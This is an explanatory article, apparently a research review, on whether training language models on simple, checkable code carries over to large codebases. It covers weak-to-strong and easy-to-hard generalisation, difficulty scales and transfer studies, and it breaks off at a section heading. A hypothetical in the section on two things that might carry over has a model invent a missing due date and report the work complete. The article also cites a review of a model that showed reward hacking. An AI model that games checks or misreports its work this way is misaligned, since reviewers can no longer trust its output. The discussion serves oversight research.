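# Whether training on simple programs carries over to complex code

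## The problem: people can check a short program but not a large codebase

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Its training text includes a lot of source code, so it can write programs as well as prose. This first stage of training, called pretraining, produces a capable model that does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further with supervision, which is any signal from outside the model that indicates what a good output is. Examples include worked solutions, right-or-wrong labels, preferences between two answers, automatic tests and reviewers' comments.

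Each of these signals is only as reliable as the judgement behind it. A competent programmer can reliably judge a short program, but can read only a fraction of a codebase, the full set of files that make up a piece of software, and may miss faults even in that fraction. One response is to supervise the model only on simple code, where the signal is reliable, and hope that the training carries over to complex code. Researchers call this carry-over easy-to-hard generalisation, meaning doing well on hard tasks after supervision on easy tasks only.

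Suppose a company needs a function that turns text such as "25/04/2026" into a date that other code can calculate with. The function might be fifteen lines long, and a reviewer can read it in a few minutes and try a dozen inputs. The billing system that calls this function has hundreds of files, which work out when invoices are due, add late fees and renew subscriptions for customers in several countries. Changing how the system charges late fees is a repository-level task, which means changing an existing codebase of many files rather than writing one self-contained function.

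### How developers train a model to write code

A generator is a model that writes code. An evaluator is a model that scores, ranks or criticises that code, and it may start from the same pretrained network. Checking code seems easier than writing it, because the generator has to produce a date function that works, while the evaluator only has to notice that a given function fails on 29 February. Many proposals for supervising strong models rely on checking being easier, but that assumption needs evidence for large programs.

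Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of imitation learning, further trains a model to reproduce given solutions. Developers collect requests paired with programs they trust, then adjust the model to make those programs more likely answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of outputs and makes the better output in each pair more likely. It doesn't require anyone to write a perfect program, but someone has to be able to tell which of two programs is better.

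Reinforcement learning with tests needs no example solution. The generator writes a program, a computer runs it against automatic tests, and the generator earns a reward when the program passes. Over many attempts, the generator writes more of the kinds of program that pass. The usual measure of success is the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that pass the tests. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that by October 2025 developers were training all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and that the gains were most striking where answers are easy to verify. Code is easy to verify only when it has good tests, whatever language it is in.

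An older variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's opinions instead of tests. People compare pairs of answers, an evaluator called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the generator then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

### The million-line program

Reinforcement learning from human feedback works when the people comparing answers can tell which is better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, then at OpenAI, 2023) considers what happens when they cannot. It gives the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the and code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. A model trained on human feedback might still behave well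 on such code, but nobody knows how training on cases people can judge would generalise to cases they cannot.

The team could not run that experiment directly, so it built an analogy in which a small model plays the part of the human. First it trained the small model on correct labels. It then used that model's predictions on new examples, mistakes included, as the labels for a much larger model. Finally it trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well the large model could do with ideal supervision. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

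(large model on weak labels − small model) ÷ (large model on correct labels − small model)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model scores 80% when trained with ideal supervision, and the large model scores 70% when trained on the small model's labels, then weak supervision has recovered half of the 20-point gap.

The large models consistently beat their supervisors. On 22 language classification datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of about GPT-2's level typically recovered around half of the gap. Adding a training term that encouraged the large model to be confident, even where it disagreed with the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Results were more mixed on chess puzzles and poor on reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) puts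 the usual recovery on that task at roughly 10%. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong model's error, traces the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective, and warns that a strong model trained too long on weak labels will overfit to them.

Weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard generalisation are different problems, though they often appear together. If a junior reviewer judges every change to the billing system and is often wrong, the supervision is weak-to-strong, because the labels cover the hard cases but are unreliable there. If the same reviewer checks only date functions and gets nearly all of them right, the supervision is easy-to-hard. A model trained on the billing judgements may learn to reproduce the reviewer's mistakes. A model trained on the date functions has few mistakes to copy, but it may learn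 a rule that works for short functions and fails elsewhere, and nothing in its training would correct that.

Burns and colleagues also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, in an appendix that is more relevant to code review than their main result. They trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, using ratings based on human play to measure difficulty. The models improved on the test set as a whole, often including puzzles much harder than those they had trained on. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as the same models without this training, or slightly worse. On language tasks, with the number of examples fixed and every label correct, accuracy generally rose when the training set included harder examples, although large models trained on easy examples often did well. The models date from 2023, and none of the tasks involved writing software. Still, the chess result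 suggests that a model's average score on "hard" code could rise without any improvement on the hardest problems.

Scalable oversight means supervising models on work that people cannot reliably check unaided. The usual methods strengthen the overseer, for instance with a second model that criticises the code, or with decomposition, which splits a task into smaller ones and combines their answers. With enough such help, a person might be able to judge the billing system, and we would then rely less on generalisation. In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, Ansh treats strengthening the overseer and generalising past a weak one as two approaches to the same problem and argues for combining them. In one suggested hybrid, a human rater compares two answers after seeing a model's critique of both, and the model is trained only on the comparisons where the rater felt confident.

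Ansh also questions the habit of ranking tasks on a single scale from easy and checkable to hard and uncheckable. Some very difficult work is easy to evaluate, so developers could train models on it and hope the training carries over to another field of similar difficulty. Ansh expects this to be easier than transfer from easy tasks to hard ones. Programming offers some support for this view, since a fast sorting routine for unusual hardware may take an expert weeks to write and still have an exact test. No single step in the billing system would be difficult for a graduate. The system is hard to supervise mostly because a reviewer would have to know so many things at once.

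### What a codebase has that a function lacks

Parts of a codebase interact. Suppose a British customer's invoice is due on 3 April, written "03/04/2026", but the date function reads this in the American way, as 4 March. The billing system then adds a late fee a month early. A reviewer who looks at either piece alone will approve it, because the function is correct for an American caller and the late-fee code is correct for the date it received. "25/04/2026" produces an error at once, because there is no twenty-fifth month, but most dates in the first twelve days of a month are misread without an error. Roman Zednik of the software-testing company Tricentis told Verdict, for *Is 'nearly right' AI generated code becoming an enterprise business risk?*, that tools can check syntax and basic security patterns, but that behaviour is much harder to verify once code joins a large system with many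 interfaces.

A codebase also has requirements that nobody wrote down. A customer who subscribes on 31 January expects the next charge at the end of February. A program that counts forward to "31 February" may charge on 3 March instead, and the support staff may be the only people who know that this causes complaints. Writing down every requirement is possible but takes a lot of work. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has a test task in which a program must match payments across time zones and currencies without counting any twice. Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the task's specification runs to 3,000 words and that human experts needed 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. Even that task is tidier than ordinary work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's tasks as self-contained and well specified, whereas most real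 work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with the code.

Tests are the natural remedy, but a large system often lacks many of the tests it needs. A dozen cases cover a date function fairly well, while a billing system's tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, which may not include a refund in another time zone on the last day of a leap year. Reinforcement learning with tests gives a model no reward for handling a case that no test covers.

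Errors can also take a long time to surface. One in annual renewals, for example, may take a year to reach a customer. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) describes a New Relic study in which technology leaders rated AI-written code above their own staff's at review, but the AI-written code caused more trouble once it ran. It handled unusual inputs, simultaneous operations and complex changes of state poorly, and a reviewer scanning the change is unlikely to notice such problems. New Relic sells monitoring software and benefits from that conclusion, but the explanation is plausible because source code alone does not show how a system behaves under real load.

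### Two things that might carry over

Whether training on simple code carries over is two questions, which may have different answers. The first is whether the model has the skill to make the late-fee change so that the billing system works. The second is whether it does what the user wanted and reports honestly on what it did, which is the standard the supervision was meant to teach.

Suppose the date function is given text it can't parse. The user wanted an error, but a model could return today's date so that nothing crashes. In fifteen lines, a reviewer sees this at once and marks it down, and after enough such corrections the model stops doing it in short functions. Now suppose the same model is rewriting the late-fee code and finds a customer record with no due date. It may stop and mention the gap, which would mean the standard has carried over from short functions, or it may fill in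 a date and say the work is complete. The model is equally skilled in both cases, and someone reviewing a change across forty files may not be able to tell which happened.

Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also be able to tell whether that code does what the user asked, so supervision need only draw out this ability. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's summary of the work, asks whether a strong model will follow its weak supervisor's "underlying intent". The argument makes it possible for the standard to transfer to complex code, but a model may represent what the user wanted and still produce something else if that scored well in training. Their own results offer modest support at best, since recovery was poorest on reward modelling, the task closest to judging what people want.

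Recent models suggest that being able to solve hard problems doesn't guarantee doing what the user wants. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November 2026 review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty with what the user wanted done. He also reports signs of reward hacking, or satisfying the check used in training without doing what the check was meant to measure. This is one commentator's judgement of one model, but it does show that a rising pass rate cannot settle whether a model meets the intended standard.

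### How much code already goes unread

Burns and colleagues wrote about a future model, but part of what they described is now common at work. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. In March 2026, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks of that length. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue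 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models remained weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. When METR had them design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

The tasks that agents finish alone are shorter inside companies than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their success rate was 25% for writing the code that serves OpenAI's models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* attributes the gap between benchmark results and real work to selection, because a benchmark needs tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, and real work is messier. Training with tests selects tasks in the same way, so models have had the least reliable supervision on the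 work where they are least proven.

Developers are not reading code as fast as they now produce it. A survey by the code-review company Sonar, which ITPro reported in *So much for 'trust but verify'* in January 2026, found that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet fewer than half said they review it before committing it. Osmani (2026), who helps build a coding tool, writes in *The Code Nobody Reads* that the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that nobody carefully reads eight times as much. An automated reviewer now examines nearly every change there, though a person still approves it. Anthropic reviewed past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that such a reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. All the bugs behind these incidents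 had reached production, and Osmani guesses that code that fails there often looks fine in review.

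## Splitting tasks into easy and hard, and measuring transfer

To test whether simple supervision carries over to code that nobody reads, experimenters must first decide which tasks count as simple, and this choice can determine the result. If the "hard" tasks are only slightly harder than the "easy" ones, almost any training will seem to transfer. If they are hard for reasons unrelated to how hard the code is to check, a good result is weak evidence about oversight. Experimenters can sort coding tasks by contest difficulty, the pass rates of existing models, the time a skilled person needs or the size of the change.

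### Contest levels and ratings

Programming contests are the most convenient source of difficulty labels, because many people have already tried the problems. APPS divides 10,000 problems from sites such as Codeforces and LeetCode into introductory, interview and competition levels. An experimenter can train on the introductory problems and test on the competition ones without more labelling, though difficulty still varies a lot within each level.

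Numerical ratings are finer, but someone still has to choose where "hard" begins. *SpecCoder* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code model in stages of rising difficulty on CodeContests, a Google DeepMind collection with 13,610 training problems. It counted ratings from 800 to 1,400 as easy, those up to 1,900 as medium and anything higher as hard. For xCodeEval, a similar collection kept for testing, it set the cutoff between medium and hard at 2,000. A problem rated 1,950 is therefore hard in CodeContests but medium in xCodeEval, so a claim about "hard problems" means little without the rating cutoffs.

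Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, calculated their own difficulty labels for 7,663 Codeforces problems. They used Glicko-2, a descendant of the Elo system for rating chess players, and treated each attempt as a game between the contestant and the problem. A contestant who solves the problem wins the game, and the problem's rating falls. A problem that strong contestants fail to solve ends up with a high rating. Each rating has a margin of uncertainty, which shrinks as attempts accumulate. The team rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Finding the smallest number above *n* that is divisible by *k* scores 0.06, and finding the longest piece of text that occurs twice in a string scores 0.20. A problem about connecting every point in a network using links with the smallest total weight, where the weights follow an unusual rule, scores 0.58.

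The reference solutions to these problems average about 325 tokens, or a few dozen lines of code. Contest problems become harder mainly because the idea behind the solution is harder to find. So an experiment that trains on easy contest problems and tests on hard ones varies the ingenuity a program needs far more than its size, but the billing system is difficult to supervise because of its size and its connections.

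### Pass rates and the Rasch model

Model pass rates can measure the difficulty of any task that has tests, including changes to a whole repository. The experimenter runs several models on each task and labels a task hard if few of them solve it. But a raw pass rate also depends on which models were run. If weak models solve half of one set of tasks and strong models solve half of another, the second set is harder, even though both have a pass rate of 50%.

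Item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, separates the two influences. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which has one number for each test-taker's ability and one for each task's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P is the probability of success, which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. A model with ability 1 has about an 88% chance of solving a task of difficulty −1, because the difference is 2 and 1/(1 + e⁻²) is about 0.88. On a task of difficulty 3, the difference is −2 and the chance falls to about 12%. P depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. Analysts therefore usually fix the scale by setting the average ability or difficulty to zero. They estimate abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit a grid of which models solved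 which tasks.

Ding and colleagues used a version of the Rasch model with an extra term for lucky guesses. With four answer choices, a test-taker of ability 1 facing difficulty 3 has a 25% chance of guessing correctly plus 12% of the remaining 75%, or about 34% in total. Guessing a working program is so unlikely that the plain Rasch model is usually enough for code.

The model can also be used to test for transfer. If training on easy programs raises one general coding ability from 1 to 2, the pass rate should rise from 88% to 95% at difficulty −1 and from 12% to 27% at difficulty 3. A gain on the easy tasks but not the hard ones would suggest that the training taught something narrower. The weak-to-strong study's chess models showed roughly this pattern, improving overall but not on the hardest puzzles. This inference fails if the hard tasks are so hard that the pass rate stays near zero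 even if general ability improves.

Difficulty for models may be a poor guide to difficulty for people. Ding and colleagues estimated the difficulty of three existing question sets from the answers of thousands of language models, then asked people which question in a pair was harder. The rankings matched best on school mathematics. Many participants said they could not easily rank the science and common-sense questions, and *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that human and model difficulty can differ. Difficulty for people matters more for oversight, because the reason to train on easy code is that people can judge it. Pass rates also depend on the quality of the tests, so a difficult task with three weak tests will look easy.

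### Human time as a scale

METR's time horizons can also serve as a difficulty scale, with human time as the unit. The original paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), timed people with relevant expertise on the same tasks that the models attempted. For each model, METR then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve has nearly the same form as the Rasch model:

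P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log horizon − log task time)))

The logarithms of the horizon and the task time serve as ability and difficulty, respectively. METR gets the difficulties from people, so they don't depend on which models took the test. It also estimates a slope for each model, which shows how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If the slope is 1 and the logarithms are natural ones, the formula for the chance of success simplifies to horizon ÷ (horizon + task time). A model with a four-hour horizon then has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 25% chance on a twelve-hour task.

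Hours are easier to interpret than points on a rating scale and apply to a date function and a billing system alike, but they are less exact than they look. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that it leaves out failed human attempts, often because people failed for irrelevant reasons, and that counting them would make tasks look longer. When several people succeed, it takes the geometric mean of their times; an ordinary average would be about 25% higher. Nobody was timed on most of the longer tasks, so their times are estimates. This is a drawback for a study of easy-to-hard generalisation, which would label those tasks hard.

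METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes a way to estimate a model's time horizon from only its average score on a set of tasks, by finding the horizon that would produce that average given the tasks' lengths. On METR's own tasks, this estimate was usually within 25% of the full method's result. It becomes unreliable when the horizon is far from the typical length of the tasks, so scores on ten-minute functions are a poor basis for estimating performance on week-long changes.

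### Why length and size are not enough

The number of lines or files changed is the easiest measure of difficulty to collect for repository-level tasks, because version-control software records it automatically, but it is also the crudest. A tool can rename a function across forty files in seconds, while a programmer may need a day to find the one line that puts the day and month in the wrong order for British customers. The size of a change is also known only after somebody has made it, and two programmers may solve the same problem with changes of very different sizes.

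Measuring difficulty by time avoids some of these problems, but tasks of equal length can still differ greatly in difficulty for a model. In OpenAI's figures for its own research agents, the estimated success rate fell by only 11 percentage points when task length doubled from 2–4 hours to 4–8 hours. The rate varied by 54 points across kinds of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

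These comparisons are rough. The kinds of work may differ in typical length, which could account for part of the 54 points. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), the company warned that changes in those choices may explain some of the improvement since March. But METR reports other results that task length alone doesn't seem to explain. It estimates horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although price should reflect the hours of work involved.

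Splitting tasks by length alone can mislead in either direction. If the short tasks are all date functions and the long ones are all server code, a failure to transfer may come from the change of subject. An experimenter can guard against this by comparing short and long tasks of the same kind, or by splitting the same tasks in two ways and checking whether the result holds. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach, splitting questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge by seven measures, including school grade, expert rating, question length and number of reasoning steps. Models did worse on harder questions by every measure, but the measures correlated only weakly with one another, so questions that were hard by one measure were often not hard by another.

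### Hard to do and hard to check

All the scales so far mainly measure how hard a task is to do, but oversight depends on how hard the result is to check.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to do** | Turning "25/04/2026" into a date. A dozen inputs will expose most mistakes. | Deleting a line that stops two payments from running at once. The fault appears only when two payments arrive together. |
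| **Hard to do** | Rewriting a 20,000-line program in another language. Both versions can run on the same data. | Writing software for a new kind of scientific analysis. Nobody has a correct output to compare with. |

The rewriting example comes from The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, which describes a project that rebuilt STAR, a program for matching fragments of genetic material to places in a genome. The team ran the old and new versions on 10,000 yeast fragments, and for the simpler type of fragment the results agreed in 99.815% of cases. This comparison replaces most of the work of reading the code, though someone still has to investigate the disagreements, and yeast may not exercise every part of the program. Across the report's eight projects, the agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically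 correct.

The two hard-to-check cells are the ones that matter for oversight, because a developer there has to rely on what the model learned elsewhere. Tests can directly supervise work that is hard to do but easy to check. The payment example counts as easy when difficulty is measured by human time or lines changed, so an experimenter might put it in the training set and trust a reviewer's approval of it. That would put a wrong label among the supposedly reliable ones.

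Li and colleagues trained their model to write programs and to check them by picking the better of two programs for the same problem. They measured the difficulty of each comparison by the difference between the two programs' test scores, rather than by the problem's rating. A comparison was easy if, for example, one program passed 90% of the tests and the other 20%, and hard if the scores were within 30 percentage points of each other. An easy problem can therefore yield a hard comparison, as when two date functions differ only in how they treat 29 February.

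Evidence from outside ordinary programming suggests that the distinction affects current agents. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers rejected both of the agents' papers, but in other evaluations agents have made progress on research tasks with easily verified results. The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

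Even with better labels, measuring success on hard tasks requires knowing the right answers, so experimenters choose hard tasks that somebody can check. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may therefore not extend to questions that people cannot label reliably with any amount of effort. Contest problems have the same limit, because each comes with tests. Most experiments on code therefore measure transfer from tasks that are easy to do to tasks that are hard to do but still easy to check, and readers have to infer what would happen when checking is hard. An experimenter can narrow that gap by doing a slow, thorough check once, at the end. For example, experts might spend a week auditing each change to a billing system, while the training uses only labels that an ordinary reviewer could give in ten minutes.

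### Three baselines and the gap recovered

Once the tasks are split, measuring transfer requires three versions of the same model: one with no extra training, one trained on easy tasks and one trained on hard tasks. All three are tested on the same hard tasks, none of which appear in either training set. The two training sets should also be the same size, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from the amount of training data rather than its difficulty. Hase and colleagues used 160 examples in each set for the methods that adjust or add to a model's parameters, because they had few hard questions and needed to keep most of them for testing.

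The gap recovered compares the two gains:

gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) ÷ (hard-trained − untrained)

If the untrained model passes 20% of the hard tasks, the easy-trained model 32% and the hard-trained model 36%, easy training adds 12 points and hard training adds 16. The gap recovered is 12/16, or 75%. The formula resembles the one from the weak-to-strong study, except that the lower baseline is the same model before training rather than the small supervising model. Hase and colleagues prefer this baseline because a large untrained model may already beat a small trained one, and what the model could do before training should not count as a gain from easy training.

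This percentage is informative only when hard training makes a substantial difference. If the three models score 30%, 31% and 31.5%, the gap recovered is 1/1.5, or 67%, which is almost as high as the 75% above. On a test of 200 tasks, those scores mean the models solved 60, 62 and 63. If the easy-trained model had solved one more task, the gap recovered would have been 100%, and with one fewer it would have been 33%. If hard training had gained nothing, the formula would have divided by zero. Such small gaps are especially likely with models that already write good code before the experiment.

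The formula is also misleading when the easy-trained model does better than the hard-trained one. With scores of 30% untrained, 36% after easy training and 33% after hard training, the gap recovered is 200%, because the hard-trained score is no longer the best that supervision can achieve, as the formula assumes. The results are even harder to interpret when hard training lowers the score. Scores of 30%, 33% and 29%, in the same order, give −300%, although easy training helped. Scores of 30%, 27% and 26% give 75%, the same as in the first example, although both kinds of training made the model worse.

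Training on easy code could plausibly work better than training on hard code, even for solving hard problems, because hard training data is more likely to contain errors. A reference solution to a difficult problem may pass an incomplete set of tests and still be wrong. Hase and colleagues simulated this with science questions by mislabelling hard examples twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on the easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on the hard data.

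The remedy is to publish the three scores with the number of test tasks, and to treat the ratio as a summary of the scores. Readers also need to know how the experimenter split the tasks and how far apart the two groups are. The experiment must have enough test tasks to tell the scores apart, and the answers to the hard tasks must not influence any training decision.

Ding and colleagues sorted their training tasks into seven bands of difficulty instead of dividing them into easy and hard. They trained a separate copy of a model on each band, tested every copy across the full range, and subtracted from its results those of a copy trained on the same number of randomly chosen tasks. In competition and school mathematics, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the benefit was usually greatest where training and test difficulty were similar. Training on the harder bands often generalised much worse than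 training on the random mixture, which is another reason to doubt that models trained on hard tasks mark a ceiling. On chess puzzles, with much smaller models, the benefit spread further from the training band. The team labelled its Codeforces problems by difficulty but did not run the experiment on them, so it did not measure transfer between difficulty levels in code.

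## Imitation: fine-tuning on solutions to easy programs

Supervised fine-tuning is the natural first test of transfer in code because it needs only correct solutions. The experimenter fine-tunes the generator on easy programs that a reviewer has read and run, such as the date function, then counts how many of the generator's programs for hard tasks pass their tests.

The training works one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or a bracket. The generator assigns a probability to each token of the trusted solution, given the request and the part of the solution before it. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss:

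loss = −Σ log P(next token | request, solution so far)

A token to which the generator gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3. The loss measures resemblance to the reference solution rather than correctness. A generator that tends to swap the day and the month has a higher loss only at the few tokens where the swap would show, while one that prefers different variable names has a higher loss throughout, even though its function would work. The loss also doesn't measure performance on hard tasks, so a generator that learns to write fifteen-line functions in this reviewer's style fits the training data as well as one that learns to write correct programs.

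### The evidence that easy examples are enough

Much of the optimism about this method comes from Hase and colleagues, who tested open models of up to about 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. Their main results are for Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, and they used a lighter form of imitation than fine-tuning. They put eight or ten solved easy questions in the prompt and then asked a hard question, without changing the model's parameters.

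| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test | Gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| Science and mathematics (MMLU) | High school | College | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| Yes/no trivia (StrategyQA) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% | −21% to 165% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8k) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |

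Only the school science figure is precise. The trivia interval includes zero, so that result alone does not rule out that easy examples had no effect. The other intervals are wide because the hard test sets were small and, on some of them, even hard examples added little. The consistent results across question sets and models are better evidence than any single percentage.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, and made only about a dozen updates. Fine-tuning recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on three of the question sets and less on the word problems. Examples that were further below the test questions in difficulty recovered less of the gap. On college questions, prompts with eighth-grade questions recovered 74% and prompts with third-grade questions recovered 57%.

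Hase and colleagues think that easy examples work because they bring out knowledge the model already acquired in pretraining. On a mixture of easy and hard word problems, Llama-2-70B answered 5% correctly with no examples and 56% with eight. Eight problems are too few to teach arithmetic, but part of the gain may come from learning the answer format, since the scoring required an exact match and a model without examples may not state its answer in the expected form. The team tested this on two of the other question sets by filling the prompt with very simple questions in the right format. Scores still depended on how difficult the examples were, so format alone did not explain the results. The team could not rule out that the models had seen some of the hard questions, with their answers, during pretraining.

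### The evidence that transfer fades with distance

Kordi and colleagues reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (November 2025). They estimated the difficulty of each question in six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge by fitting a Rasch model to the answers of more than 4,000 language models per benchmark. They sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time, tested each resulting model on the other nine bins, and compared its results with those of the same model before fine-tuning.

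Models improved mostly on bins close to the one they were trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to one of Hase's question sets, models trained on the easiest bin improved on neighbouring bins but deteriorated quickly from the middle of the scale upwards. Far from the training bin, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. The reverse also happened on BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, where training on the hardest bins made models worse at easy questions. On school science, training on any bin barely changed accuracy. On the word problems, training transferred moderately well for the Qwen models but hardly at all for the Llama models.

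Bins from the smaller benchmarks hold only about 75 to 130 questions each, so a change of a few points in one bin could be chance. The overall pattern is less likely to be chance, because it recurred across model sizes and families and matches what Ding and colleagues found in mathematics.

### Why the two studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to how they measured difficulty. They compared their model-based scores with human measures using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. The highest values were 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in the word problems. But the correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps in the competition problems and −0.28 for answer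 length in MMLU-Pro. If human difficulty predicts model difficulty this poorly, a set of questions that people find easy contains many that are hard for models, and a model trained on it has not really been trained on questions that are easy for models.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried a model-based measure of difficulty and still found strong transfer. A weak correlation between human and model difficulty would help oversight, where human difficulty matters more, because a developer who collected only programs that people can check would also collect many that are hard for the model. Whether the correlation is weak for code is unknown, and a change to the billing system is probably hard for both people and models.

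The number of bins also matters. Hase and colleagues compared an easy group with a hard group, but with ten bins an experimenter can train at one extreme and test at the other. Their drop from 74% to 57% with third-grade questions suggests that they would have found weaker transfer if the groups had been further apart.

The starting models also differed. Llama-2-70B was a base model, while all seven models in the later study had already been trained to follow instructions. If training on easy examples mainly teaches a model to answer questions correctly, an instruction-tuned model has already learned this, and further training can only add something new or do damage. The later study also trained its models much more heavily, adjusting every parameter over five passes through each bin, or roughly 50 updates for the smallest benchmark and 750 for the largest. This gives a model more opportunity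 to pick up habits that suit only the narrow band of questions it was trained on.

The studies also used different baselines, since Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training and Kordi and colleagues compared it with no training. Both could be right, because easy data may be almost as good as hard data for a model that gains little from either. Kordi and colleagues left out the scores for models tested on their own training bin, so their results can't be used to calculate the gap recovered.

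Neither study had a model write a program. A wrong step in a word problem usually makes one answer wrong, but a program has to run correctly on inputs its author never saw.

### From single functions to chains of functions

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Unlock the Correlation between Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more direct test on code at ByteDance. They wrote 100 short Python tasks on topics such as sorting and string handling, and experts wrote a function to solve each. A program then chained two, three or four of these atomic functions into a composed function by passing the output of one to the next. A composed task might ask for a function that sorts a list of numbers, removes the duplicates and adds up the rest. The program ran each composed function on ten sets of made-up inputs and discarded any function that crashed or always gave the same result.

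The team divided the 100 atomic functions into three groups and built composed functions only from atomic functions in the same group. The generator, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, could train on all the atomic functions and on composed functions from the first group. The team tested it on 1,000 composed functions from the third group, so it had seen every part of the test programs on its own but had never seen those parts joined.

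| Fine-tuning data | Pass rate on new compositions |
|---|---|
| Atomic functions only | Below 9.7% |
| 5,000 composed functions only | Below 9.7% |
| 50 composed functions, plus the atomic functions six times over | 54.7% |
| The same mixture, with the atomic tasks and code slightly rewritten | 9.7% |
| The same mixture, with the atomic tasks translated from Chinese to English | 12.6% |

The generator did not learn to combine functions when trained only on individual ones, and training on composed programs did not make up for functions it had never seen. When the training data included both, 50 composed examples were enough, and 500 gave a worse result. This is encouraging for anyone with a limited budget for expert review, who could have experts check many small functions and only a few dozen larger ones. However, the run on individual functions alone included each function once, while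 the successful mixture included it six times, so repetition may explain part of the difference.

The last two rows of the table are less encouraging. The test tasks were in Chinese, and translating only the atomic instructions into English cut the pass rate by more than three quarters. Adding examples of translation in both directions brought it back up to 23.5%. A programmer who knew how to remove duplicates from a list could do it whichever language the request came in, so the generator seems to have linked particular wordings to particular pieces of code. It also did poorly on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of short Python problems, so the fine-tuning that taught it to chain these functions had damaged its general programming ability.

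### Programs longer than any in the training data

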